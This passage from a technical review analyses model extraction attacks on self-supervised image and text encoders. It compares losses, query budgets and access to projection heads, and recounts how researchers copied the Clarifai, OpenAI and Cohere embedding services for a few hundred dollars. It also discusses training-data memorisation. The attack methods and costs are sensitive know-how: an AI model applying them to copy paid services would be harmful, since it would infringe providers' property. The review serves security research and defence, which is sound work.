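and it reaches zero only when the copy reproduces every number. InfoNCE, the loss that SimCLR applies to projected outputs, asks for less. In its basic form, for image *i* in a batch,

$$\mathcal{L}_{i} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i, y_k)/\tau)}$$

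where *k* runs over all images in the batch. The copy's vector for a dog has to point more nearly in the direction of the victim's vector for that dog than in the direction of its vectors for other images. Length plays no part. If the victim returns (3, 4) and the copy returns (6, 8), the MSE is 12.5 but the cosine similarity is a perfect 1. A linear classifier with halved weights would work just as well on the copy, so an attacker who cares only about accuracy loses nothing by ignoring length.

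The soft nearest neighbour loss also compares the matching pair with the mismatched ones. Its original form uses squared distance instead of angle, so vector length again affects the loss.

### Labels against representations on one victim

For their main comparison, Dziedzic and colleagues trained a SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10 that returns 512 numbers. For a victim that returns labels, they added a final layer to the same encoder, trained it to classify CIFAR-10 images, and returned only the highest-scoring class. After the attack, they removed the last layer of the copy trained on labels and evaluated the rest with the usual linear evaluation, as they did for the copy trained on representations. They tested the copies on CIFAR-10, STL10 (photographs in mostly the same ten classes) and SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers).

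| What the copy learned from | Loss | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself, for reference | | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Representations | Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Representations | InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Representations | MSE | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Representations | Wasserstein distance | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| Labels | Not given | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |

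The paper's main results are 75.5% with representations and 66.9% with labels. The first figure matches the InfoNCE result, for which the attacker sent 9,000 queries. The description of the comparison doesn't give the loss or the number of queries for the label attack, so it's unclear whether the two attackers sent the same number.

Representations don't always beat labels in the table. An attacker who received representations but trained with the Wasserstein distance, which compares distributions, did worse on CIFAR-10 and STL10 than the one who received labels. On CIFAR-10, results with the best and worst losses differ by 13 points, while results with labels and InfoNCE differ by 8.6.

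The gap is much larger on SVHN, at 31.5 points, as one would expect. A label from the victim such as "truck" or "frog" gives almost no information about how to tell a 3 from an 8, whereas a representation may contain the edges and curves that distinguish digits. The advantage of representations is therefore greatest on tasks unrelated to the labels.

The CIFAR-10 column also has a problem. The 9,000 queries came from the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so unless the evaluation used only the other 1,000, the copy had already trained on most of the images it was tested on, though without their labels. Another variant, trained with a supervised contrastive loss, did use those labels and reached 78.5%, which Dziedzic and colleagues attributed to the labelled queries. The STL10 and SVHN columns don't have this problem.

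### Query count and query images

Dziedzic and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 encoder with images from the SVHN training set. The copy therefore learned from nothing but house numbers, and they tested it on CIFAR-10:

| Queries | MSE | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1% | 35.7% | 39.3% |
| 1,000 | 43.4% | 38.6% | 40.0% |
| 5,000 | 55.6% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| 10,000 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
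| 20,000 | 58.1% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| 50,000 | 61.6% | 71.8% | 70.9% |

MSE is competitive with few queries but barely improves after 10,000, while the two contrastive losses gain about ten more points. Compared with the earlier table, the choice of query images has a large effect. With InfoNCE, 9,000 CIFAR-10 images gave 75.5% and 10,000 house-number images gave 59.3%. This 16-point gap is almost twice the gap between representations and labels, although some of it may come from the overlap with the test images.

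The attack also worked on a larger victim, a ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images that returns 2,048 numbers per image. The victim scored 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 71.5% on CIFAR-100. Copies trained with InfoNCE scored 65.2% and 35.1% with 50,000 ImageNet queries, and 80.0% and 57.0% with 250,000. With 200,000 queries, a copy trained with MSE scored 56.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0% for one trained with InfoNCE.

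The copy came much closer to the victim's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, reaching 90.5% with 200,000 queries when the victim had 91.9%. But it had already reached 88.5% with 50,000 queries, so this task barely separates a good copy from a poor one. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, since accuracy on SVHN was 61.5% with 100,000 queries, 48.3% with 200,000 and 71.5% with 250,000.

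### Three kinds of output from the same victims

*Can't Steal?* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a broader comparison. They trained ResNet-18 encoders with four self-supervised methods, including SimCLR, and added a linear layer to each to make a classifier. The attacker received the label, the probabilities for all classes, or the representation. They used plain mean squared error (MSE) as the loss for attacks on representations. They measured accuracy and agreement, which is the fraction of test images on which the copy and the victim pick the same class. Agreement is fidelity applied to classifiers built on the encoders.

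With a SimCLR victim trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10 images as queries, the copy's agreement with the victim was 0.785 when the attacker used representations and 0.712 when it used labels. When the attacker had only SVHN images, agreement was 0.507 using representations and 0.192 using labels. Random guessing among ten classes would give about 0.1, so the label attack with SVHN images had almost failed. Attacks using scores (class probabilities) also did worse than those using representations. With STL10 images as queries, the copy's accuracy was 0.359 using probabilities and 0.500 using representations.

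Part of the gap of 0.315 on SVHN may come from extra labelled images rather than from the victim's answers. A classifier for animals and vehicles has to give each house number one of its ten labels, so the attacker trains the copy on pairs such as a picture of a 7 and the label "truck", and never on a picture of a truck. Stealing the encoder doesn't involve pictures of trucks either, but before the test the attacker adds a linear layer and trains it on labelled CIFAR-10 images. Sha and colleagues describe this extra step only for stolen encoders.

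Dziedzic and colleagues retrained the last layer of their label-trained copy, which raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 65.6% to 66.9%. That copy already worked fairly well, so retraining might do much more for a copy trained on images of house numbers.

An attacker who steals a classifier wants its answers on one task, while an attacker who steals an encoder wants features for many tasks. Linear evaluation on several datasets measures how useful the features are across tasks, which a copy trained on labels was not built for. Agreement on one task measures how well a copy reproduces the classifier's answers, but the attacker with the stolen encoder may use labelled data that the other attacker lacks.

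An attacker who wants a classifier may not need to steal an encoder. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025), which deals with networks for data such as social or citation graphs, the attacker builds an encoder locally, uses it to find the most informative inputs, and only then starts querying the victim.

### Cont-Steal

Sha and colleagues argued that MSE wastes information because it treats every image separately. Their own attack, Cont-Steal, sends one augmented view of each image to the victim, gives another to the copy, and uses the loss

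$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i,y_k)/\tau)+\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat{y}_i,\hat{y}_k)/\tau)}$$

The first sum in the denominator comes from InfoNCE. The second is new and pushes apart the copy's own vectors for different images.

With CIFAR-10 queries, agreement rose from 0.785 under plain MSE to 0.845. With STL10 queries, it rose from 0.499 to 0.829 in the paper's table of methods, though the text reports a gain of only about 0.21. Most of the improvement comes from using a contrastive loss at all, since ordinary InfoNCE reached 0.826 and 0.806 in the same table. According to the text, the new sum had a much larger effect on another victim, from 0.314 to 0.817. But the labels in the table with those figures suggest that the researchers had removed the first sum instead, which fits the InfoNCE results better.

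In a rough comparison with STL10 queries, changing the loss raised accuracy about twice as much as changing the type of output. Using representations instead of probabilities raised accuracy from 0.359 to 0.500, and then replacing MSE with InfoNCE raised it to 0.797.

Cont-Steal needs many queries because it makes new views of the images in every pass through the data, and each view needs a new answer from the encoder. Sha and colleagues estimate that an attack costs about $12, compared with $59 to train the SimCLR victim. Their prices imply that $10 of this paid for 10,000 queries at $1 per thousand. But if the attacker has 10,000 images and makes 100 passes, the published algorithm sends a million queries, which would cost $1,000.

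### Fewer queries per image

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, found a way to use augmentations without paying for them. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to give similar vectors to an image and its altered versions, so the attacker can query the original once and use the answer for all its views. If 𝒜(*x*) is a random view of image *x* and *d* is the distance between two vectors, the loss for one image is

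$$\mathcal{L}(x) = d\big(f(x),\hat{f}(x)\big)+\lambda\, d\big(f(x),\hat{f}(\mathcal{A}(x))\big)$$

where λ sets the weight of the augmented views. Liu and colleagues used λ = 20. They tested the idea on a CIFAR-10 encoder with 2,500 ImageNet images, and measured accuracy on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes, where the victim scored 80.7%:

| Method | Queries | Accuracy on traffic signs |
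|---|---|---|
| Train an encoder on the same 2,500 images with SimCLR, without the victim | 0 | 71.4% |
| Match the victim's representations, no augmentation | 2,500 | 51.5% |
| Match them on new views, with a new query for each | 252,500 | 79.1% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.2% |

The approximation cut queries by 99% without lowering accuracy. The first row may be even more important, because it shows that an attacker who ignored the victim and trained on their own images scored 20 points higher than one who used plain matching, and only 8 points lower than one who used StolenEncoder. The label comparisons by Dziedzic's and Sha's groups lack this control, so they don't show how much of a copy's accuracy came from the victim.

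Liu and colleagues got nearly the same result by querying with images from the victim's own training set (78.8%) as with ImageNet images (79.4%). Variety in the query images may matter more than similarity to the training data. That could explain the poor results from SVHN's house numbers, which are far less varied than ImageNet images.

In *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023) doubted that an encoder produces similar enough outputs for different views of an image, especially when the image is unlike its training data. Their method, RDA, queries the victim with several crops of each image, typically ten, and averages the outputs into one target called a prototype. All further training uses the stored prototypes. The loss combines a contrastive part like Cont-Steal's with a part that matches the prototype's length and direction.

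They compared the methods on a CIFAR-10 encoder, using the same 2,500 images each time. The figures are the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a share of the victim's:

| Method | Queries | Share of the victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | 2,500 | 63.4% |
| StolenEncoder | 2,500 | 79.0% |
| Cont-Steal | 250,000 | 80.4% |
| RDA, one query per image | 2,500 | 83.8% |
| RDA, ten queries per image | 25,000 | 85.9% |

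With one query per image there is nothing to average, so RDA's lead over StolenEncoder in that row must come from its loss and the way it trains the copy. Averaging adds another two points but takes ten times as many queries. An attacker with a fixed number of queries should use them on new images first. With 2,500 queries, RDA reached 76.4% accuracy from 2,500 images and 65.4% from 500 images with five crops each.

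The ranking of the simpler losses depends on the set-up. On traffic signs, Liu and colleagues got 79.4% with ordinary distance and 61.1% with cosine distance. Wu and colleagues found the reverse, with 32.8% for MSE and 55.5% for cosine similarity. The two groups used different targets, and Liu's classifier had two hidden layers while Wu's was linear, which may explain part of the difference. Averaged over seven tasks, RDA's full loss scored 73.3% and cosine similarity alone scored 72.5%.

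### Do more numbers make an encoder easier to steal?

Dziedzic and colleagues argued that encoders are vulnerable because their answers are large. By the count in the previous section, a representation of 512 numbers can carry almost 5,000 times as many bits as a ten-class label. The copies trained on representations were better, but by a far smaller factor. The experiments also changed the content of the answer along with its length, since a label describes one task, while a representation describes the image in a form useful for many tasks.

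A cleaner test keeps the same encoder but reduces the detail in its output, as Liu and colleagues did while looking for defences. When the victim returned only the 100 largest of its 512 numbers and set the rest to zero, the copy's accuracy on traffic signs fell from 79.4% to 78.7%. With ten numbers it was 61.4%, and with one it was 21.1%. Rounding all 512 numbers to one decimal place gave 77.1%. Returning more numbers therefore helped the attacker, but the largest 100 provided nearly all the benefit.

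Attacks that use scores vary just as widely in accuracy, even when the victim returns the same amount of output per query. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier. With probabilities or logits and 5,000 queries, its copy reached 88.8% accuracy, compared with the victim's 93.9%. Five earlier methods reached between 10.7% and 13.4%, close to guessing. The attacker's methods and tools can evidently matter more than getting a longer output from the victim.

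### Larger victims and newer experiments

The direct comparisons of labels with representations, from 2022, used encoders of the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 class, which have roughly 11 and 21 million parameters. Attacks that used only representations have worked on larger models. Sha and colleagues attacked publicly available encoders, including a vision transformer (ViT) and the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs. With STL10 queries, their Cont-Steal attack reached agreement of 0.942 on the ViT and 0.905 on CLIP, while plain matching stayed near 0.55 on both. Agreement was only 0.624 on a third encoder, MAE.

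Liu and colleagues copied CLIP's image encoder using 113,000 images (less than 0.03% of the number CLIP was trained on) and 54 hours on one graphics card. The copy's accuracy was between 93% and 101% of CLIP's on handwritten digits, clothes, house numbers and traffic signs. These tasks are narrow, whereas CLIP's main attraction is that it can match pictures to arbitrary descriptions.

A copied encoder can be paired with the text encoder only if it reproduces the victim's vectors with high fidelity. Rotating the vectors does no harm under linear evaluation, but they no longer line up with those of the text encoder. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same alignment in models that link graphs to text. The text encoder in these models is usually public, so an attacker who trains a copy with MSE to match the victim's graph representations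 closely can pair it with that encoder and classify graphs the copy has never seen.

In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) tested extraction of larger models using labels only. They built each victim classifier by training a new final layer on a public encoder, and gave the attacker a public encoder too. With 5,000 labels for ImageNet images, an attacker using ViT-L/16, a transformer with about 300 million parameters, agreed with a CIFAR-10 victim built on the same encoder on 94.3% of test images. It agreed with a victim built on ResNet-18 on 73.2%.

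Much of the 94.3% agreement follows from accuracy alone. The victim was right on 97.6% of the images and the copy on 94.5%, so the two had to agree on at least 92.1%. The copy of the ResNet-18 victim was more accurate than the victim, at 83.0% against 80.7%. It could hardly have learned this from the labels it received, so the extra accuracy came from its own encoder. On harder tasks, the same number of labels, 5,000, produced lower agreement with the ViT-L/16 victim, at 60.5% for 67 types of indoor scene and 62.9% for 256 kinds of object.

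## Experiments with projected outputs and access to the head

Companies that sell encoders return *y* and keep the projection head private, if they still have it. Dziedzic and colleagues tested whether an attacker would benefit from access to the head or its outputs. For the encoder they attacked, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Research on what projection heads do suggests that the result could differ for other victim encoders and other tasks, and that the head may matter more for the privacy of the training data than for copying the encoder.

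### Three attacks on one encoder

The victim was the SimCLR encoder from the comparison of labels with representations, and each attack used 9,000 queries from the CIFAR-10 test set. In direct extraction, the copy learned from *y*. In "Recreate Head", the attacker saw only *y*, but first trained a substitute for the missing head and used it to train the copy. In "Access Head", the copy learned from the victim's projected outputs *z*. The table also includes direct extraction with InfoNCE, which the paper reports separately.

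| Attack | Loss | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself, for reference | | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Direct extraction | Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Direct extraction | InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Recreate Head | Not given for the copy | 59.9% | 52.8% | 56.3% |
| Access Head | InfoNCE | 75.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% |

Dziedzic and colleagues compared the two head attacks with the soft nearest neighbour version of direct extraction, and concluded that neither recreating the head nor having access to it is critical. Direct extraction beats Access Head by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on STL10, and trails it by 2.5 on SVHN. But the two attacks differ in their loss as well as in what the attacker sees. When both use InfoNCE, Access Head is ahead by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 points on the same three datasets, in that order. Switching direct extraction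 from the soft nearest neighbour loss to InfoNCE changes its accuracy by −1.4, −2.5 and +2.3 points, so the loss explains nearly all of the apparent difference.

The same mismatch could have led to the opposite conclusion on another victim, an encoder trained on SVHN. When Dziedzic and colleagues attacked it, direct extraction did better with InfoNCE than with the soft nearest neighbour loss by 7.9, 5.8 and 7.6 points on the same three tasks. If they had compared the attacks there with the same mix of losses, access to the head would probably have looked very valuable.

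The remaining gains of 0.1 to 0.4 points are small. On CIFAR-10, 0.1 points is ten of the 10,000 test images. All three differences favour Access Head, but they come from the same two copies, so they aren't independent. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars for this comparison.

The paper's tests of a defence that adds noise to the outputs give a rough idea of how much such results vary. Two rows without noise appear to describe the same attack, but the copies scored 53.1% and 52.2%. Three rows for an honest customer who received vectors without noise give 66.7%, 66.9% and 67.1%. Training a new classifier on the same vectors may therefore shift accuracy by 0.4 points, as much as the largest gain from access to the head.

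### Which kind of access the attacker had

The paper says that the Access Head attacker trained on *z* with InfoNCE, but not which head the copy used during training. The copy must have had one, because InfoNCE can only compare vectors of the same length, and this victim's *y* has 512 entries while SimCLR's *z* usually has 128. The attacker could have trained a new head along with the copy, which requires only projected-output access, or put the victim's own head on the copy, which in practice requires its weights. *On stealing and defending self-supervised models* (Dziedzic and Papernot, 2020), a blog post dated 2020 but describing the 2022 experiments, points to public code for all of them, which should settle the question.

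If the attacker trained a new head, *z* alone was as useful as *y* on these tasks, even though the head discards information. If the attacker used the victim's head, having its weights brought almost no benefit. Either way, the experiment does not cover an attacker who trains on *y* and *z* together, or one who runs the head on vectors they choose.

### Recreating a head from representations

The procedure that Dziedzic and colleagues describe for recreating a head leaves the victim's encoder as it is and goes as follows:

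1. Make two augmented views of each image.
2. Send both views to the victim and store the two representations, *y* and *y*′.
3. Pass both representations through a new head to get *z* and *z*′.
4. Compute the loss between *z* and *z*′, and adjust the weights of the new head to reduce it.
5. After repeating this over many images, pass the victim's representations through the new head before computing the loss that trains the copy.

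Because the attacker never sees an output of the victim's real head, the resulting head may compute quite a different function, even though it does a similar job.

The procedure relies on knowing how the owner trained the victim, but in the experiment the victim was a SimCLR encoder and the attacker trained the head with SimSiam, a different self-supervised method. SimSiam pulls the two views of an image together without pushing different images apart. That alone would allow a trivial solution in which every image gets the same vector, so SimSiam puts a head on only one of the two branches at a time and blocks the gradient through the other. An attacker who used SimCLR's own loss might have done better than 59.9%.

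A recreated head can also hurt extraction by discarding information the copy should learn. Suppose the first number in *y* describes an object's shape and the second its colour, and two views of one image give (2, 5) and (2, 1). A head that keeps only the first number makes the views agree perfectly. If the attacker trains the copy through this head, the copy can return (2, 5), (2, 0) or (2, 900) without penalty. In direct extraction with MSE, the copy would have to match both numbers.

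The extra views may hurt the attack even more. Each image takes two queries, so if the limit of 9,000 includes both, the attacker can use only 4,500 different images. In the tests of the noise defence, an attacker with 9,000 queries and no added noise reached 66.3% on CIFAR-10 with the MSE loss, but only about 53% with InfoNCE and two augmented views per image. In the main experiments, where neither loss used augmentations, both gave 75.5%. The 13-point gap therefore probably comes from the views, and it is nearly as large as the 15.6 points between Recreate Head and direct extraction with InfoNCE. This also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that new images are a better use of queries than extra crops.

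Dziedzic and colleagues write that recreating the head lowered accuracy with MSE but raised it with InfoNCE, SimCLR's own loss. They give no figures for the improvement. The 59.9% in the table is far below the result for direct extraction with InfoNCE, so it presumably comes from a different loss. A recreated head may therefore help some attackers, but the published numbers include no example.

### What projection heads discard

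Classifiers do worse on *z* than on *y*, by an amount that depends on how the owner trained the encoder. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), Meehan, Bordes and colleagues measured this gap for five self-supervised methods, using linear classifiers for ImageNet. With SimCLR, accuracy was 54.1% on *y* and 44.2% on *z*, a gap similar to what Chen and colleagues had found. Across all five methods, the gap ranged from about 5 to 29 percentage points.

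A head can discard information without making the vector shorter. In VICReg, another of the five methods, the head has three layers and expands *y* from 2,048 numbers to 8,192. The training loss makes the outputs for different views of the same image similar, while keeping each output number varied and uncorrelated with the others. A classifier trained on the 8,192 numbers still scored at least 14 points lower than one trained on the original 2,048.

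Two theoretical accounts treat this loss of information as part of the head's purpose. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on an encoder's performance on later tasks, and concludes that a good head filters out whatever the contrastive loss doesn't need. It also proposes ways to limit the information that passes from *y* to *z*, which improved the encoders in its experiments. An owner who follows this advice gives customers a better *y* and would also make *z* a poorer target for an attacker.

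*Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) divides the features of an image into those of the subject, the foreground and the background, and assumes that training with the contrastive loss uses only the subject features. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, *z* might then describe the dog and little of the sand. In practice the division is unlikely to be this clean, since backgrounds also help to tell one photograph from another.

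A third study, *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), examined where in the network dimensional collapse occurs, meaning that output vectors hardly vary along some directions. In SimCLR encoders trained without a head, the output of the encoder's last layer collapsed. Training with a head moved the collapse to the head's last layer and left many more active directions in the encoder's last layer. The encoder's second-to-last layer barely changed in either case. Collapse therefore mainly affects whichever layer feeds the contrastive loss, and in an encoder with a head, that layer produces *z*.

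Their mathematical argument uses a single linear layer. Let the layer multiply its input *v* by a matrix *W*, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of *v*, which describes how much the input varies in each direction. The variance of the output along a unit vector *p* is

$$p^\top W\,\Sigma\,W^\top p = q^\top \Sigma\, q,\qquad q = W^\top p$$

If the input varies in every direction, this is zero only when *q* = 0, so the layer's own weights must have removed that direction. Manna and colleagues tested the idea by regularising only the last layer's weights, and SimCLR's accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose by more than 1%. The theory leaves out activation functions and normalisation, though the experiments used ordinary networks.

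A collapsed direction can still carry some information. For example, a layer might keep the first of two numbers and multiply the second by 0.01. If both inputs have variance 1, the outputs have variances 1 and 0.0001. A copy trained with cosine similarity would learn almost nothing about the second number, because it hardly affects the angle between vectors. But an attacker who receives enough decimal places can multiply the second output by 100 before training. Rescaling *z* in this way might recover some of what the head seems to have discarded, unless the service rounds its outputs. Manna and colleagues warn against judging *y* and *z* by comparing their ranks, since the two vectors have different sizes and functions.

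### What this predicts for an attacker who sees only *z*

A copy trained on *z* should do well at recognising the main object in a picture, and worse on properties that the victim's augmentations change. In SimCLR, those are the crop, left-right orientation, colour and sharpness. The tasks in the Access Head experiment are a weak test of this prediction. CIFAR-10 and STL10 only require identifying the object, and a truck is still recognisable in grey or slightly blurred. SVHN is a better test of orientation, since a mirrored digit can be hard to read, but colour matters little there too. The near tie between *y* and *z* is therefore compatible with a large loss of information about colour.

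The copy may not lose the full 10 points that separate *z* from *y* in a SimCLR encoder, for another reason. An attacker who trains a new encoder and a new head to reproduce *z*, then discards the new head, repeats the arrangement that made the victim's *y* better than its *z*. Gupta and colleagues treat the head as part of the loss rather than part of the network, and in those terms the attacker is training a new encoder with help from the victim's loss. A copy trained to produce *z* directly, with no head of its own, would be less protected against losing information.

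The prediction also depends on the victim encoder. SimCLR's 10-point gap is towards the lower end of the range that Meehan and colleagues measured. If a service returned *z* from an encoder with a gap of 20 or 30 points, both attackers and honest customers might do noticeably worse than if they received *y*.

### Training data in *y*, *z* and the head

Releasing an encoder's outputs may expose its training images as well as help an attacker copy it, and for some encoders *z* reveals much more about those images than *y* does. Meehan and colleagues studied "déjà vu memorisation", in which someone who has only an uninformative part of a training image can use the model to recover specific facts about the whole image. In one example, they used a patch of plain water from a training photograph to work out that the photograph showed a black swan.

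Meehan and colleagues tested whether an encoder had memorized particular photographs, as opposed to learning general associations, such as the one a model might make between water and water birds. They split part of ImageNet into two sets and trained one encoder on each. They then took a training image from the first set, cut out a piece of background that excluded the labelled object, and computed its vector with the first encoder. They found the 100 images with the closest vectors among 500,000 others and guessed the most common label. They repeated this with the second encoder, which had not been trained on that image. The déjà vu score is the difference in accuracy between the two encoders on the 20% of images where each was most confident.

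For VICReg's *z*, the score rose from under 10 points after 250 passes through the data to over 30 after 1,000. On the 1% of images where the attack was most confident, it named the object correctly nearly 95% of the time. Meehan and colleagues estimated that the encoder had memorised at least 10% of its training images in this sense.

The results for the separate layers differ between VICReg and SimCLR:

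| Where the attacker looks | VICReg | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Representation *y* | Almost no memorisation | About as much as in *z*, and clearly more than in VICReg's *y* |
| Projected output *z* | Strong memorisation, mostly from the last two layers of the head | Weaker than in VICReg's *z* |

Withholding *z* therefore protects VICReg's training data fairly well on this test, but does little for SimCLR's. Using only SimCLR's *y*, Meehan and colleagues inferred from patches of water that the original photographs showed dams. They warn that keeping the head private may not be enough.

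The VICReg result is consistent with the rule that *z* adds nothing to *y*, because that rule concerns what an attacker can learn about the encoder. The head also learned from the training images, so *z* can reveal something about them that the encoder never stored. VICReg's head is large enough to hold such information. With layers of 8,192 numbers, it contains about 151 million weights, more than three times as many as the ResNet-101 encoder below it, whereas the SimCLR head in the same study has fewer than 5 million. Meehan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the number of layers in the head, and its size may contribute as well.

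The test also measures how easily an attacker can find the information, rather than how much there is. A nearest-neighbour search detects only information that noticeably changes the vector. A fact that has little effect on distances in *y* may become obvious in *z* because the head amplifies it. An attacker who has *y* and the head's weights could compute *z* from saved representations and run the search on their own machine. With projected-output access, the same search would need 500,000 queries for the comparison images, plus one for each private crop. In both cases the attacker must already have part of the training image.

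How much an encoder memorises also depends on the owner's choices. Changing SimCLR's temperature, or the weight that VICReg gives to matching views, greatly reduced memorisation with little effect on accuracy. The results also depend on how memorisation is measured. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) compared déjà vu with its own score, SSLMem, and found that the two gave different results for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images. Masked autoencoders scored much higher than other methods on déjà vu, perhaps because hiding most of a picture trains the network to link small pieces of background to the object. The contrast between VICReg's layers might therefore look different under another measure.

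### An experiment that would separate the levels

A proper comparison would attack the same victims at each level of access, and change one thing at a time:

| The attacker receives | Compared with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| *y* | Nothing from the victim, only the same images | The value of the victim's answers |
| *z* | *y* | The effect of what the head discards |
| *y* and *z* | *y* | The value of *z* as an extra target |
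| *y*, and *g*(*v*) for chosen vectors *v* | *y* and *z* | The value of running the head |
| *y* and the weights of *g* | *y*, and *g*(*v*) for chosen vectors *v* | The value of exact gradients and unlimited use |

Every attacker should have the same query images, the same architecture for the copy and the same total number of queries, including requests to the head. Researchers should test several losses at each access level, because using one loss for all levels could favour *y* or *z*, and choose among them on separate validation images. To make the results for *y* and *z* comparable, they should train each copy both with and without a new head of its own.

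The number of repetitions needed depends on the size of the effect. The two apparently identical attacks that scored 53.1% and 52.2% suggest a standard deviation of about 0.6 points between runs, although an estimate from two runs is very rough. If it is right, detecting a true difference of 0.4 points with 80% probability would take about 40 copies at each level, while detecting a difference of three points would take only a handful. Copying several independently trained victims would also show whether a result holds for SimCLR in general or only for one encoder.

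The tests should include tasks where *y* and *z* are likely to differ, such as identifying an object's colour, whether the image is mirrored, or how blurred it is. To measure fidelity, researchers could fit a linear map from the copy's representations to the victim's and measure its error on new images. The victims should include at least one method with a small gap between *y* and *z* and one with a large gap. Access to the head is most likely to matter, if it matters at all, when the gap is large and the task depends on information the head was trained to discard.

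## Copying commercial embedding services

So far, researchers have mostly attacked encoders they trained themselves or downloaded. Two groups have also copied commercial encoders without knowing how the companies had built them. They copied Clarifai's image encoder in 2022 and text encoders from OpenAI and Cohere in 2024.

### Clarifai's image encoder

Liu and colleagues tried their StolenEncoder attack on General Embedding, which Clarifai sold for $3.20 per thousand queries. They didn't know its architecture, training method, training data or even the image size it worked with. They sent 5,000 random images from STL10, paid $16, and trained the copy in about six minutes on one graphics card. They then trained a small classifier on each encoder for four tasks:

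| Task | Accuracy with Clarifai's encoder | Accuracy with the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Clothes | 89.6% | 88.2% |
| House numbers | 67.2% | 68.4% |
| Traffic signs | 61.0% | 58.2% |

Running the same four tasks through Clarifai's API cost $931.60, because Clarifai charged for each of the about 291,000 training and test images. Stealing the encoder cost less than 2% of that, and the copy can process any number of images without a fee. Liu and colleagues notified Clarifai of the problem.

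The tasks are a weak test of what Clarifai's customers were paying for. On traffic signs, Clarifai's own encoder scored 61.0%, well below the 71.4% of the encoder that Liu and colleagues trained without a victim. The two set-ups differed, including in image size, but the figures suggest that an attacker interested in traffic signs may not have needed Clarifai. The Clarifai test did not include an encoder trained without a victim, so it is unclear how much of the copy's accuracy came from Clarifai's outputs.

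### OpenAI's and Cohere's text encoders

Text encoders are often used for search. A program computes a vector for every document in advance, computes another for the user's query, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two encoders sold for this purpose, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0.

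The training data was up to 8.7 million texts from MS MARCO, a public collection of real search queries and web passages, each paired with the vector that the victim returned for it. Each copy started from one of two public models, BERT base with 110 million parameters or BERT large with 340 million. The copy averages BERT's last-layer vectors over all the tokens in a text. If the average differs in length from the victim's vector, which has 1,024 numbers for Cohere and 3,072 for OpenAI, a linear map converts it to that length. Training increased the cosine similarity between the copy's vector and the victim's.

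Tamber and colleagues put the cost of the vectors at $88 from OpenAI or $68 from Cohere. Training the larger copy cost about $198, for 268 hours on a graphics card that rents for $0.74 an hour. Copying either service therefore cost less than $300 in total.

The next table gives search quality as nDCG@10, on a scale from 0 to 100. This measure scores the top ten results, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. The MS MARCO columns average two sets of test queries on the passages that supplied the training texts, and the BEIR columns average 17 other search tasks, from medical literature to financial questions. The copies are the BERT large versions.

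| Queries encoded by | Documents encoded by | Cohere, MS MARCO | Cohere, BEIR | OpenAI, MS MARCO | OpenAI, BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Victim | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy | Copy | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |
| Copy | Victim | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| Victim | Copy | 71.6 | 47.3 | 69.9 | 49.7 |

On familiar text, the Cohere copy matched the original and the OpenAI copy came within three points of its original. On BEIR, both copies scored just under six points below the originals on average, but the gap varied widely between tasks. The OpenAI copy scored 88.0 to the original's 88.9 at finding duplicate questions, but 40.0 to the original's 54.7 on financial questions.

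The Cohere model was easier to copy than the OpenAI model. With only 100,000 training texts, which would cost less than a dollar, a BERT base copy of the Cohere model scored 67.5 on MS MARCO, while the same kind of copy of the OpenAI model scored 59.4. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere's model, like the copy, started from a version of BERT, because its public tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is BERT's, it accepted at most 512 tokens, and its vectors are as long as those of BERT large. They advise companies to start from a model that attackers can't guess. Their explanation is plausible, but the Cohere and OpenAI models also differ in vector length and probably in much else, and two services are too few to separate the causes.

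Cohere had also published its vectors for MS MARCO and BEIR to help researchers. An attacker could download them as training data without querying the service, so Cohere would have no queries to detect.

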